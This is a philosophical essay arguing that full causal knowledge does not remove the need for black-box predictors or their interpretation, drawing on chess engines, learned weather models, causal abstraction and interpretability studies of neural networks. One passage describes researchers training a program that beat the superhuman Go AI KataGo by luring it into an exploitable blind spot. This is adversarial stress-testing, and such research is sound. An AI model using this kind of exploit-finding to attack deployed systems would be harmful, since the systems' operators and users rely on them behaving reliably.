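This reply largely succeeds, but it expands what counts as knowing every cause. A full causal model covers a fixed set of variables. A model that already includes a card's exact shade can't treat "red" as a separate cause, because no one can make a card non-red while keeping it scarlet. Knowing the causes at every level would therefore require a collection of models and rules for translating between them, which theories of causal abstraction try to provide. Someone who knew the physics of every pigeon and card would have the information needed to build all of these models, but would not yet have built any of them.

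Building these groupings is what people usually call interpretation. There are 15 ways to sort four cards into groups and 115,975 ways to sort ten, and most of the groupings are useless. Laplace's intelligence could check each one against the condition for irrelevance, keep the good ones, and choose among them according to who was asking. It would then have done the same work as a scientist who decides to look at redness. So the defender can include the results of interpretation in perfect causal knowledge, but that doesn't show that interpretation was never needed.

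Part of this dispute is about words. As Putnam himself saw, it matters little whether the particle-level account of the peg is a terrible explanation or not an explanation at all. Whether "perfect causal knowledge" includes higher-level causes is also a matter of definition. Either definition is fine, as long as one doesn't use the broad one to argue that everything has an explanation and then the narrow one to argue that nobody had to do any interpreting.

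The disagreement between Woodward and Franklin-Hall is more substantive. If some explanations are better than others for reasons unrelated to human limitations, then even Laplace's intelligence would have a reason to think in terms of brokers and orders. Otherwise, it would not need to. Proportionality and conditional irrelevance are fairly good reasons to think there are objective facts about which details matter for a given outcome, but much weaker reasons to think any one level of explanation is best when no outcome has been specified.

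Whether a given system has a useful higher level is also a substantive question. Suppose the pigeon pecked at scarlet and green but not at crimson or blue, and the two colours it pecked at had nothing else in common. Then no variable like "red" would summarise its behaviour, and the full list of cards and responses would be the best possible explanation.

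## Whether a fully known system can always be computed

The replacement argument assumes that people can get from a full causal model every answer they would otherwise get from a black-box predictor. The model does determine those answers, but people have to work them out with limited time and measurements. The intelligence Laplace imagined had neither limit. For everyone else, the calculation may take too long, or the result may depend on differences in the starting conditions that are too small to measure. A black-box predictor can help when the calculation is slow, but it can't supply a missing measurement.

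### Why inference can take too long

Suppose that a full causal model contains 40 hidden yes-or-no variables, written together as $h$, between the symptoms $x$ that a doctor observes and the outcome $y$ that she wants to predict. The direct method is to add up the probabilities of every combination:

$$P(y \mid x) = \frac{\sum_{h} P(y, h, x)}{\sum_{y'}\sum_{h} P(y', h, x)}.$$

The sum on top has one term for each of the $2^{40}$ combinations, or about 1.1 trillion terms. A computer that handles a billion terms a second would need about 18 minutes. With 80 hidden variables, it would need about 38 million years.

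A simple causal graph often allows a shortcut. If the 40 variables form a chain that ends in $y$, one can calculate the probabilities for each variable from those for the one before it. Each link takes four multiplications, so finding the overall probability of $y$ takes 160 instead of a trillion.

No known shortcut works for causal graphs in general. In 1990, Gregory Cooper proved that exact inference is NP-hard in belief networks, which are graphs that specify each variable's probability given its parents. NP-hard problems are at least as hard as a large family of puzzles and planning problems that no known method solves quickly in every case.

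Computing a probability from a fully known causal model can be as hard as solving a logic puzzle. Suppose a puzzle has 40 statements, each true or false, and a list of conditions on them. A causal model can represent it with 40 coin tosses that decide the statements and a final variable that is "yes" if all the conditions hold. The mechanisms are trivial and completely known, but "yes" has a probability above zero only if the puzzle has a solution. Anyone who could always compute such probabilities quickly could therefore solve every such puzzle quickly.

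Approximate inference is also NP-hard, as Paul Dagum and Michael Luby proved in 1993. If the puzzle has exactly one solution, the probability of "yes" is about one in a trillion, and an estimate within 50% of the true value would have to distinguish this from zero. In *An Optimal Approximation Algorithm for Bayesian Inference*, Dagum and Luby (1997) explain that the result holds even when only one variable has been observed, but concerns networks whose probabilities may be arbitrarily close to 0. They also offer an approximation algorithm for networks without such extreme probabilities.

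These results concern the worst case. *A combination of exact algorithms for inference on Bayesian belief networks* points out that the time grows exponentially only if the type of network is unrestricted, and that some classes of network are much easier. So the theorems don't show that a causal model of pneumonia, say, would be too hard to use. They don't favour black boxes as such either, because a neural network that was quick to train and run and answered every query correctly would itself be the fast general method that most computer scientists think does not exist. An opaque predictor can help only if it is accurate on the cases people actually meet, and it would still make errors on others.

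### Sensitivity to initial conditions

Some systems are easy to compute one step at a time and still impossible to predict far ahead. Take a number between 0 and 1, double it, and drop the whole-number part:

$$x_{t+1} = 2x_t \bmod 1.$$

Repeatedly doubling a number and keeping only the fractional part, starting from 0.3, gives 0.6, then 0.2, then 0.4. The mechanism contains no randomness and no hidden causes. But suppose we can measure the starting value only to one part in ten billion. The error doubles at every step, so it fills the whole range after about 33 steps, since $2^{33}$ is about 8.6 billion. Measuring a thousand times more precisely would extend the forecast by only ten steps.

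After that, the full causal model still gives a correct forecast, but only in probabilities. The number is as likely to be above 0.5 as below it. Certainty would require knowing the complete state, which here is the exact starting value. A black box with the same measurement can't do better, because no forecast scores better on average than the true probabilities.

The atmosphere is the best-known system of this kind, and meteorologists usually put the limit of detailed forecasts at around two weeks. A learned model can obscure this limit. In 2023, Tobias Selz and George Craig made tiny changes to the starting conditions of Pangu-Weather, a neural network from Huawei. Such changes grow very fast at first in physics-based simulations, but they did not in Pangu-Weather. The network probably gets this part of the atmosphere's behaviour wrong, since the result would otherwise mean that weather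 is predictable without limit.

### Chess and Go

In chess, nobody lacks causal knowledge or measurements. The rules fix exactly what each move does, and the board shows practically everything that matters. Even the value of a position under perfect play follows from the rules. Let $v(s)$ be 1 if the player to move can force a win from position $s$, 0 if the best result is a draw, and −1 if the player must lose. If $s_a$ is the position after move $a$, then

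$$v(s) = \max_a\,[-v(s_a)],$$

and one can in principle work backwards from finished games to the opening position. *Learning to Play* (2026), a book on games and machine learning, puts the number of positions at $10^{47}$ for chess and $10^{71}$ for shogi, or Japanese chess. No computer will get through them.

Chess programs therefore look some moves ahead and estimate how good the resulting positions are. For decades the estimate came from a formula that people could read. The open-source program Stockfish, for example, added up weighted scores for material, pawn structure, king safety and other features that experts had chosen.

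DeepMind's AlphaZero used a deep neural network instead. As Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017) describe in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, the network takes in the board and produces a probability for each move, $p$, and an estimate of the final result, $v$. A search procedure then plays out possible continuations, favouring moves that the network rates highly and that the search has not yet tried often. The programmers supplied the rules and no other knowledge of the game. AlphaZero started with random play against itself, and training adjusted the network's parameters $\theta$ to reduce

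$$(z-v)^2 - \pi^{\top}\log p + c\lVert\theta\rVert^2.$$

The first term brings the estimate closer to the actual result $z$. The second brings the move probabilities closer to $\pi$, the moves the search preferred after looking ahead, and the third keeps the parameters small.

*AlphaZero* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2018) summarises the full evaluation, in which the program played 1,000 games of chess against Stockfish, winning 155 and losing six. It also won 91.2% of its shogi games against the champion program Elmo, and 61% of its Go games against its own predecessor, AlphaGo Zero. In chess it examined about 60,000 positions a second, compared with Stockfish's 60 million. The two programs ran on different hardware, so the match wasn't a pure comparison of methods, but it is hard to explain how AlphaZero won while examining a thousandth as many positions a second unless its network's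 estimates were very good.

Stockfish's developers later drew the same conclusion. In 2020 they added a small neural network trained on the scores that a moderately deep search had given to millions of positions. Stockfish's *Introducing NNUE Evaluation* reports that the network improved playing strength by more than 80 Elo points over the expert formula, enough to score about 61% against the old version. The developers removed the readable formula altogether in version 16.1.

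This is a clear counterexample to the premise that people use opaque predictors because they don't know the mechanisms. The developers knew every rule of chess, yet they replaced an evaluation they could read with an opaque one. They didn't know all the consequences of the rules, but a full causal model contains mechanisms and probabilities, not a list of everything that follows from them. If "perfect causal knowledge" had to include all the consequences, the argument would assume that every calculation had already been done.

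### Teaching grandmasters what a network had learned

Strong chess players also know all the rules of their game, but they might still learn something about it by interpreting AlphaZero. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) looked for concepts that the program used and people did not. They compared the line of play AlphaZero preferred in a position with inferior lines from its search, and treated any pattern in the network's internal activity that was stronger along the preferred line as a candidate concept.

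The researchers kept a candidate concept only if an earlier, weaker version of AlphaZero did not yet choose the right moves in positions that illustrated it, but learned to do so from examples. The first condition removed 97.6% of the candidates. The researchers then dropped 27.1% of the concepts that met both conditions, because patterns from human games could represent them about as well as patterns from AlphaZero's games.

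Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, then solved puzzles based on the surviving concepts. They studied AlphaZero's solutions and afterwards tried new puzzles on the same concepts.

| Grandmaster | Solved before studying | Solved after studying |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Together they went from 25% to 47%. Of the 13 concepts, they did better on eight, the same on three and worse on two.

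In one puzzle, a grandmaster moved a bishop to a natural developing square. AlphaZero first moved the bishop elsewhere, which provoked Black into advancing a pawn, and then retreated the bishop to the square the grandmaster had chosen. The advanced pawn exposes Black's king, so a later queen sacrifice that would otherwise lose now works.

The study is small, and it had no comparison group of grandmasters who studied AlphaZero's moves in randomly chosen positions. Schut and colleagues concede that the players may partly have learned to look for odd moves in general. They made this comparison only with the weaker version of AlphaZero, which improved considerably more with concept examples than with random positions. A solution counted as "correct" only if it matched AlphaZero's move, but this seems a reasonable standard given how well the program plays.

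The result still counts against the claim that someone who knows all the mechanisms has no use for interpretability. The rules of chess determine that the queen sacrifice works, and a grandmaster who knew the rules had missed it. But the players saw only positions and moves that interpretability methods had helped to select, not the network's internals. The researchers find it hard to say exactly what the puzzles for one concept have in common, so it's unclear how much of AlphaZero's understanding anyone has put into human terms.

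How much of a network's computation can be described in human terms may vary between networks and within them. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* shows that many familiar chess concepts can be read from AlphaZero's network, although it was trained without human games. *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess* (Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues, 2025) examines a different network that plays at grandmaster level. That network's early layers encoded concepts such as control of the centre with up to 85% accuracy. Accuracy dropped to between 50% and 65% in the deeper layers, which contribute more to the network's strong play.

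### Physics-based and learned weather forecasts

Unlike chess players, weather forecasters have neither the complete state nor a full causal model. Physics-based models solve their equations on a grid and use approximate formulas for clouds and anything else too small for the grid to capture. Forecasters' causal knowledge is good but partial, and so far it has not made black boxes unnecessary.

GraphCast, a neural network from DeepMind, uses the current weather and the weather six hours earlier to predict the weather six hours ahead, then repeats this step to forecast ten days. DeepMind reported in 2023 that a full forecast took less than a minute on a single specialised chip, while physics-based forecasts take hours on a supercomputer. DeepMind compared GraphCast with the high-resolution forecast from the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF), widely regarded as the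 best in the world. GraphCast was more accurate on about 90% of 1,380 combinations of variable, altitude and forecast length.

Its successor GenCast, from 2024, produces a range of possible forecasts, which suits the weather because it is so sensitive to its starting conditions. GenCast takes about eight minutes to produce each 15-day forecast, and it beat ECMWF's physics-based equivalent on 97% of 1,320 such combinations. The developers made both comparisons themselves. But in February 2025 ECMWF began running its own learned model, AIFS, alongside its physics-based one. ECMWF estimates that AIFS uses about a thousand times less energy per forecast. *Beyond Linear Superposition* (2026) describes current learned models as matching or exceeding ECMWF's operational forecasts several days ahead.

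GraphCast's weather predictions still depend on causal knowledge, because it learned from 40 years of ERA5, a dataset that ECMWF produced by combining past observations with a physics-based forecasting model. The physics model fills in the weather at the places and heights where nobody measured it. *Mechanistic Interpretability Tool for AI Weather Models* (2026) says that developers optimise such networks to reproduce a dataset "without regard to prior physical knowledge". This is true of the training objective, but a lot of physical knowledge went into making the dataset.

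ERA5 probably also explains how a network can be more accurate than the kind of physics model that helped produce its training data. Observations repeatedly correct the physics model in ERA5, so the network can learn what usually happens where the approximate formulas are wrong. A network would not be more accurate than an exact causal model, but its speed advantage might well grow, since an exact model of every cloud would take even longer to run.

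### Training a network on a known simulator

Scientists in many fields now deliberately build black boxes from causal models. Particle physicists and epidemiologists, for example, often have a simulator, a program that generates data from assumed causes. Running the simulator is usually manageable, but inferring which causes produced the observed data can be as hard as the theorems about inference suggest.

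The running example of exposure, disease and test shows the difference. Simulating a patient means drawing her three background factors at random and applying the three mechanisms. To estimate the chance of disease after a positive test, we could simulate 10,000 patients, keep the 1,760 or so who test positive, and count how many are ill. This works because positive tests are common. If the observation turned up only once in a billion simulations, nearly all the computing would be wasted.

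Simulation-based inference replaces the counting with a neural network. One draws causes $\theta$ from their known probabilities, runs the simulator to get data $x$, and repeats this many times. The network then learns to output a distribution $q(\theta \mid x)$ that gives high probability to the causes behind each simulated dataset. If $p(\theta \mid x)$ is the distribution that the causal model implies, the average training loss is

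$$E[-\log q(\theta \mid x)] = E[-\log p(\theta \mid x)] + E_x\big[D\big(p(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,q(\cdot \mid x)\big)\big].$$

The last term, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the network's answer is from the true one. It is zero only when the two agree, so with enough simulations and a flexible enough network, training brings the network close to the true answer, which nobody could calculate directly. Trained on simulated patients, the network would estimate a risk of about 69.2% for someone with exposure and a positive test. Training may take a lot of computation, but each later patient's estimate takes a fraction of a second.

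Such a network is a black box that exists only because somebody had a causal model. People with complete causal knowledge might build many opaque predictors to save time. The replacement argument leaves out this possibility and presents causal models and opaque predictors as rivals.

### Interpreting a stand-in or only checking it

If a network merely stands in for a known causal model, understanding how the network works may seem unnecessary, because the model already describes the world and the network only has to give the same answers. Stockfish's developers judge the chess engine by its results, playing tens of thousands of games between an old version and a new one. With a simulator, people can generate as many fresh cases as they like and compare the network's answers with the causes they put in. Weather forecasters don't have a perfect simulator, but they can check today's forecast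 against tomorrow's weather.

This is often enough, but a network can pass a common check while ignoring useful evidence. The check is whether, for example, 70% of the simulated patients with a score of 70% are ill. A network that ignored the test result and gave every exposed patient 20% and every unexposed patient 5% would pass, because those are the true rates of illness in the two groups. Its average squared error would be 0.081, while the lowest possible is 0.047. One can calculate that minimum in a model with three variables and see that the network is missing something. But people want the network for models where exact inference is infeasible, and nobody knows the minimum error for those.

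Checks also miss rare failures. Tony Wang and colleagues trained a program to exploit KataGo, a Go program that plays at a superhuman level, and their program won more than 97% of its games against KataGo. It won mainly by luring KataGo into losing a large ring of stones that even an amateur would have seen was in danger. Years of play against strong opponents had not exposed this weakness, but a deliberate search for failures did, and Wang and colleagues did not need to look inside KataGo to find it. The case supports more rigorous checking at least as much as it supports interpretation.

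*Towards mechanistic understanding in a data-driven weather model* (MacMillan and Ouellette, 2025) is the most detailed attempt to interpret a learned weather model. It examines whether GraphCast represents anything a physicist would recognise. At each of about 41,000 points on the globe, a layer of GraphCast holds a long list of numbers that mean little individually. MacMillan and Ouellette trained a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites each list as a combination of a few "features" chosen from a dictionary of thousands.

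One feature was active where there were tropical cyclones, in all the major ocean basins. As a cyclone detector, it had an F1 score of 0.48, where 1 means finding every storm with no false alarms. The best single neuron scored 0.01. Other features rose and fell with the extent of Arctic and Antarctic sea ice, which is not among GraphCast's inputs or outputs. MacMillan and Ouellette describe the sea-ice finding only as a correlation. They also found daily and seasonal rhythms when they repeated the procedure on an untrained copy of GraphCast, so a feature that follows the seasons alone is not evidence that the network has learned anything.

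They also intervened on the cyclone feature. Strengthening it inside GraphCast made the predicted storm stronger, and weakening it made the storm weaker. The altered winds and pressures remained consistent with each other, as physics requires. This is good evidence that GraphCast uses something like the concept of a cyclone in its forecasts, which comparing forecasts with outcomes would not have shown.

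Researchers have built on this in 2026, though the field is still small. *Mechanistic Interpretability Tool for AI Weather Models* presents software for visually exploring a weather network's internal activity. *Beyond Linear Superposition* uses a more flexible autoencoder and claims the strongest evidence so far that physically meaningful concepts emerge in learned forecasters. *Tropical Cyclone Attributes in Sparse Autoencoder Features of an AI Weather Model* compares 3,589 features on three measures and repeats part of the analysis with five random seeds. This repetition matters because sparse autoencoders trained on the same data can learn different features, and a feature found in only one run would reflect the autoencoder more than the weather model.

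It is still unclear whether any of this makes forecasts more trustworthy. MacMillan and Ouellette found that some features in GraphCast follow the grid on which it does its calculations and often have nothing to do with the weather. These features look like a defect, but the researchers don't know whether they make the forecasts worse. Interpretation identified a possible problem, but finding out whether it is one would require measuring the forecasts.

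Where forecasters have many past cases, they can probably learn most of what they need to know about a model by checking its predictions against them. Interpretation is more useful for the most extreme storms, because there are few cases to check. Critics already argue that learned models predict extremes badly. A forecaster who can't yet test a network on such a storm has some reason to care whether it actually represents cyclones or relies on a shortcut that happened to work for weaker ones.

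## Whether knowing every weight of a neural network explains it

GraphCast's developers do not have a full causal model of the atmosphere, but they do have one of GraphCast. The same goes for anyone who holds the files of a trained neural network. Each unit computes its value from the units that feed into it, by a rule such as

$$h_j = \max\Big(0,\ \sum_i w_{ij}x_i + b_j\Big),$$

and the files list every weight $w_{ij}$ and every constant $b_j$. Karimi treats the particular input as a background factor in the network's SCM, along with any randomness the designers added.

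A trained network is probably the closest thing we have to a real case of perfect causal knowledge. Its owners know the mechanisms, and they also know the complete state, because they choose the input and can read the value of every unit. They can answer counterfactual questions by experiment, which is very difficult to do with patients. To find out what would have happened had one unit been off, they can switch it off and run the same input again. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2023) point out in *Causal Abstraction* that nobody can measure and manipulate weather, brains or economies with this precision. They write that, in an obvious sense, "we already know all the low-level causal facts" about a network.

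People call neural networks black boxes even when every weight is known. Geiger and colleagues think these low-level facts usually give people no understanding of the principles behind a network's behaviour.

We can use a network whose weights are all known to test the assumption that someone with a full causal model of a system has nothing left to interpret in it. The example can't show whether knowing the causes of disease would make a hospital's network unnecessary, because it involves knowledge of the predictor, not of the world.

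### A fully known microprocessor

Many neuroscientists hope to map every connection in a brain. To examine how much such a map would help, Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, studied the MOS 6502, the processor in the Apple I and other early computers. A team of reverse engineers had already photographed the chip under a microscope and worked out how all 3,510 of its transistors are connected. Their simulation gives the voltage on every wire and is accurate enough to run the original video games.

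Jonas and Kording treated three games, Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall, as the chip's "behaviours". They recorded the chip while each game started up, applied standard methods from neuroscience, and compared the results with what engineers know about the chip's design.

| Method | Result | What engineers know |
|---|---|---|
| Sort transistors by their connections | Several apparent types | There is only one physical type |
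| Remove one transistor at a time | 1,565 removals had no effect, 1,560 stopped every game, and others stopped only some games | Transistors carry out simple functions such as addition, whatever the game |
| Compare each transistor's switching with the brightness of the latest pixel | A strong relationship for a few transistors | The ones shown have no direct connection with brightness |
| Average the activity in each region | Rhythms much like those in brain recordings | The rhythms are by-products of the computation |
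| Test whether one region's past activity helps predict another's | Some real influences, but a missing one in Pitfall | The accumulator, which the method cleared of influence there, does affect the registers |
| Reduce all activity to six patterns | Matches with the clock and the read-write signal | Both signals are real, but they reveal little about how the chip processes information |

Someone who had only the removal experiment might conclude that the chip contains transistors specific to Donkey Kong. Jonas and Kording call this finding grossly misleading. Most of what makes the game Donkey Kong is in the program the chip reads from the cartridge, so nobody could find it by studying the chip's wiring alone.

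Jonas and Kording take the study to show that the methods of analysis failed, rather than that complete knowledge of the chip did not help. Computer science undergraduates learn a good explanation of the chip, in which transistors make up logic gates, gates make up adders and registers, and these carry out instructions. The analyses failed to recover this explanation. *A dynamical perspective*, a review of single-cell biology, also concludes from the study that neuroscience needs new methods. So the study gives no reason to think that a fully known system can be impossible to explain.

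Jonas and Kording's study also gives some support to the other conclusion. They had a complete wiring diagram and a perfect simulation of the chip, but neither amounted to an explanation of the chip in terms of adders and registers. They already had that explanation from the chip's engineers and used it to judge the results.

The study was a rather harsh test of the methods. It covered only the start-up of three games, and Jonas and Kording concede that removing transistors might have taught them more if the chip had been repeating a single operation. They also had no measure of understanding apart from their own judgement. But a neural network is in one way a harder case than the chip. The chip's designers planned it in terms of registers and adders, while training adjusts a network's weights without any such plan, so nobody has a textbook account of the result to check an interpretation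 against.

### Testing a simpler description of a network

Without a textbook, researchers need some other way to tell whether a simpler description of a network is true. The theory of causal abstraction provides a test. Take a tiny network whose output should be 1 only if the inputs $a$, $b$ and $c$ are all 1. It has one hidden unit, $h$, and one output, $y$:

$$h = \max(0,\ a+b-1), \qquad y = \max(0,\ h+c-1).$$

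A natural description is that the network first works out "$a$ and $b$", then combines the answer with $c$. In the theory of Geiger and colleagues, checking this takes four steps:

1. Write the network as a causal model $\mathcal{L}$ whose variables are its units.
2. Write the description as a second causal model $\mathcal{H}$. Here it has the three inputs, a variable $M$ for "$a$ and $b$", and an output for "$M$ and $c$".
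3. Align the two models. Each variable in $\mathcal{H}$ gets its own group of units in $\mathcal{L}$ and a rule for translating their values. Here $M$ gets the unit $h$, with 1 meaning true. The description may ignore units that have no role in it.
4. Intervene on the network, make the corresponding intervention on the description, and compare the results.

The description is a causal abstraction of the network if, for every intervention $i$ that has a counterpart $\omega(i)$ in the description,

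$$\tau(\text{Solve}(\mathcal{L}_i)) = \text{Solve}(\mathcal{H}_{\omega(i)}).$$

"Solve" means working out the values of all the variables, and $\tau$ translates the network's values into those of the description. Intervening on the network and then translating the result should give the same values as translating the intervention and applying it to the description.

Researchers usually test this with interchange interventions. They run the network on one input, the source, and record a unit's value. They then run it on another input, the base, but replace that unit's value with the recorded one.

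| Run | Input $(a,b,c)$ | Hidden unit $h$ | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source | (1, 1, 0) | 1 | 0 |
| Base | (0, 1, 1) | 0 | 0 |
| Base, with $h$ copied from the source | (0, 1, 1) | 1 | 1 |

Neither input produces a 1 by itself, but the combination does, as expected from the description. If $h$ carries the answer to "$a$ and $b$", then setting that answer to true with $c$ equal to 1 should make the output 1.

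A rival description is that the network first computes "$b$ and $c$" and then combines the result with $a$. This description gives the correct output for all eight inputs, so comparing outputs can't show that it is wrong. But if we align $h$ with "$b$ and $c$", the rival description predicts that copying $h$ will leave the output at 0, because "$b$ and $c$" is false for the source. The output becomes 1, so the rival description is wrong about how the network works.

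Interchange intervention accuracy is the proportion of such tests in which the network and the description agree. Over all 64 pairs of source and base, the correct description scores 100% and the rival scores 81%. Always predicting 0 would score 87.5%, so the rival's score doesn't show that it is roughly right. A score below 100% is hard to interpret without such a baseline.

With a network this small, anyone can find the right description by reading the weights. Geiger and colleagues show how quickly this stops working. In their task, the network sees two pairs of shapes, and the answer is "true" if both pairs match or neither does. They set the weights of a small network by hand so that one group of units represents whether the first pair matches and another whether the second does. Every interchange intervention then gives the predicted result.

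Training the same kind of network on the task gives a very different set of weights. Geiger and colleagues write that looking at these weights provides no insight into whether the network uses the same method. The relevant information is spread across the units, so researchers have to search for a rotation, a change of coordinates that separates the two variables. They can then swap a value in the new coordinates and rotate back. The network has only a few dozen units, so size alone doesn't explain why its weights are hard to read.

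### Explanations of trained networks

Researchers have found informative descriptions of some networks that nobody designed by hand. In 2023, Neel Nanda and colleagues worked out how a small transformer, the type of network behind most language models, does addition on a clock face with 113 hours. It represents each number as an angle, using sines and cosines, and combines the angles with identities such as

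$$\cos(x+y) = \cos x\cos y - \sin x\sin y.$$

This method followed from the weights all along, but it took a good deal of analysis to see it there.

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic studied the company's model Claude 3.5 Haiku. They trained a more readable substitute for parts of the model and traced how the substitute's features affect one another. When the model had to name the capital of the state containing Dallas, features for Texas became active before it answered "Austin". The researchers then replaced the activity for Texas with activity for California inside the original model, and it answered "Sacramento". This is much like an interchange intervention, and it is good evidence that the model represents the state as an intermediate step.

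Lindsey and colleagues reported, however, that their method gave satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Even for short prompts, it captured only part of the computation, and understanding what it did capture could take hours. They had complete access to the weights, so none of these difficulties came from missing low-level facts.

### Many explanations of the same network

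A description that passes the tests might not be the only one that does. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, examined this with networks small enough that they could test nearly every candidate description. One network had two hidden layers of three units each and computed XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. There are many ways to build XOR from simpler steps. One is to check that at least one input is true and that they are not both true. Another is to check whether the first is true without the second, or the second without the first.

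The researchers first looked for circuits, meaning parts of the network that still give all the right answers when the rest is removed, and found 85. The units in each circuit could be read as logic gates in about 536 different ways on average, for a total of 45,543 readings. The researchers also worked in the opposite direction, starting from an algorithm and looking for places where the network might implement it. They tried only two of the 56 candidate algorithms for XOR and found 159 alignments with perfect interchange intervention accuracy, including at least one for each algorithm.

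The median number of explanations per network rose from 38 to 910,000 as the hidden layers grew from two units to five. In this comparison of sizes, the circuit method never found exactly one explanation for a network. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number of explanations, but only up to about four gates.

The count probably exaggerates the problem. The circuit test shows that part of a network could do the job alone, not that the network relies on it. If a network contains two copies of the same mechanism, each copy passes. Méloux and colleagues suggest stricter criteria that would require an explanation to account for the parts it leaves out. They also acknowledge that large language models may behave differently from toy networks, but reasonably ask for a demonstration. In a larger network that distinguishes handwritten zeros from ones, they found 3,209 valid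 circuits in the last few layers alone.

The alignments are harder to dismiss, because they passed a test that involves intervening on the whole network. One response is to accept several explanations as long as each is useful for predicting and controlling the network. This works well enough for an engineer who wants to change a particular output, but less well for someone who wants to know what the network will do on unfamiliar inputs, where explanations that agree on everything tested so far may disagree. Méloux and colleagues mention a related dispute over interventions that may activate "dormant pathways", parts of a network that play no role when it runs normally. An explanation based on such an intervention can help someone control the network reliably and still misdescribe how it normally works.

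Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, show that the problem becomes extreme if the translation between network and description is unrestricted. Geiger and colleagues' rotation is a linear map, which only mixes the units' values in fixed proportions, but the definition of causal abstraction doesn't require linearity. Sutter and colleagues prove that if arbitrary maps are allowed, every algorithm for a task is an abstraction of every network that solves the task. The proof relies on a few further assumptions, most importantly that every layer preserves all the information about the input.

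The rough reason is that if each input produces a unique pattern in a layer, a sufficiently complicated map can identify the input from the pattern and compute whatever the algorithm would have computed at that stage. After a swap, the map can supply a pattern that makes the rest of the network give the required output. The map then performs the computation that the explanation attributes to the network. This can't happen in the tiny network above, which discards more information than larger networks usually do. When $c$ is 1 and $h$ is 0, $b$ could be either 0 or 1, so no map can recover "$b$ and $c$" from $h$ and $c$, and the rival description still fails.

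The theorem proves only that such maps exist, so Sutter and colleagues also trained some. One task was to complete sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to". With flexible maps, they matched a simple algorithm for this task to language models with *random* weights at 100% interchange intervention accuracy. A model with random weights can't do the task, so the score can't show that it uses the algorithm. On the task with pairs of shapes, however, accuracy for one of the three algorithms stayed at around 50% with every kind of map. The researchers think this happened because the maps were still not flexible enough.

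Linear maps were much more discriminating. In the largest language model tested, they came close to a perfect match only once training had finished, and their accuracy roughly tracked the model's own performance. This is a good reason to keep translations simple, but there is evidence that networks store some information non-linearly, which a linear map would miss. Sutter and colleagues see no principled way to decide how much complexity to allow. With enough freedom in defining the variables, an explanation can fit perfectly and still explain nothing, like the claim that a pigeon pecks at the kind of card that makes it peck.

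Good explanations can also be hard to find even when they exist. GPT-2 small, a language model from 2019, has 144 attention heads, the components that move information between words. These heads have $2^{144}$ possible subsets, about $2 \times 10^{43}$. Kevin Wang and colleagues identified 26 heads that explain much of how the model handles sentences like the one about the mango. They found these heads by following the effects of individual components rather than trying every subset.

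Federico Adolfi, Martina Vilas and Todd Wareham proved in *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability* (2025) that many versions of such searches are intractable in the worst case, though some more modest versions are not. Like the theorems about inference in causal models, these results don't rule out success on the networks people build. Méloux and colleagues take the results as a sign that mechanistic interpretability may have fundamental limits. All of these searches start from complete knowledge of the weights, so more causal knowledge at that level would not make them easier.

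### Whether the missing abstraction is missing causal knowledge

Karimi, who regards all this work as exact causal discovery, adds that people can't comprehend a network by following billions of low-level nodes. Developers wrote the network's computation graph and have its weights from training, so they don't need to discover either. Researchers discover higher-level causal facts, such as that some group of units represents Texas, or that a network adds numbers by combining angles. These are the abstractions that Karimi thinks people still need.

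A defender of the replacement argument can use this to deny that neural networks are a counterexample. Someone who has the weights of the tiny network but has not noticed that $h$ carries "$a$ and $b$" is ignorant of something causal, because the claim about $h$ predicts the results of interventions and could have been false. So people who have only the weights of a large network lack perfect causal knowledge of it. Once they also had the missing abstractions, they would have nothing left to interpret.

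The defender is right that abstractions are causal knowledge, but they don't describe any further mechanism. The two equations for $h$ and $y$ are a full causal model of the tiny network, and anyone who has them could establish the claim about $h$ by calculating the 64 interchange interventions. The owners of a large network also have a full causal model of it, but they still need interpretation to understand what it does. A defender who counts the abstractions as part of perfect causal knowledge is assuming that somebody has done the interpreting, as with the pigeon and the red cards.

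The defender's phrase "the missing abstractions" also implies that there is a definite set of them to find, which the XOR network makes doubtful. Someone who knew everything about its causal structure would know that both algorithms pass the interchange test, each under its own alignments, and would still have to decide which description to use. Stricter tests may eliminate many descriptions, and a preference for simple maps already eliminates some of the emptiest ones. But researchers have to justify these standards by what they want from an explanation. Measuring the weights more precisely can't help them choose, because they already know the weights exactly.

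## Whether causal knowledge can be gained without predictive models and their interpretation

A neural network's owners can read its weights from a file, but no such file exists for a disease or an economy, so people have to work out the causes from observations and experiments. The replacement argument assumes they can do this without predictive models or the interpretation of those models, which causal knowledge is supposed to make unnecessary.

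### Why observations leave the causes open

Suppose researchers have perfect records of exposure, disease and test results for the whole population in the running example, but don't know the causal graph. At least three graphs fit the records exactly, and they imply different effects for the same intervention.

| Causal graph | Disease rate if nobody is exposed | Disease rate if every test is rigged to read positive |
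|---|---|---|
| exposure → disease → test | 5% | 9.5% |
| exposure ← disease → test | 9.5% | 9.5% |
| exposure ← disease ← test | 9.5% | 48.6% |

In the bottom row, test results cause disease, which occurs in 48.6% of people who test positive and 1.2% of the rest. Disease then causes exposure, which occurs in 63.2% of ill people and 26.5% of healthy ones. This is medically absurd, but it reproduces every count in the records. All three graphs imply that exposure and test result are unrelated among people with the same disease status, and none implies any other pattern that could tell the graphs apart.

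The records do rule out some graphs. If exposure and test result were separate causes of disease, they would be unrelated in the population, but 26% of exposed people test positive, compared with 14% of unexposed people. Anyone who knows that the test comes last can also rule out the bottom row, but that knowledge comes from outside the records.

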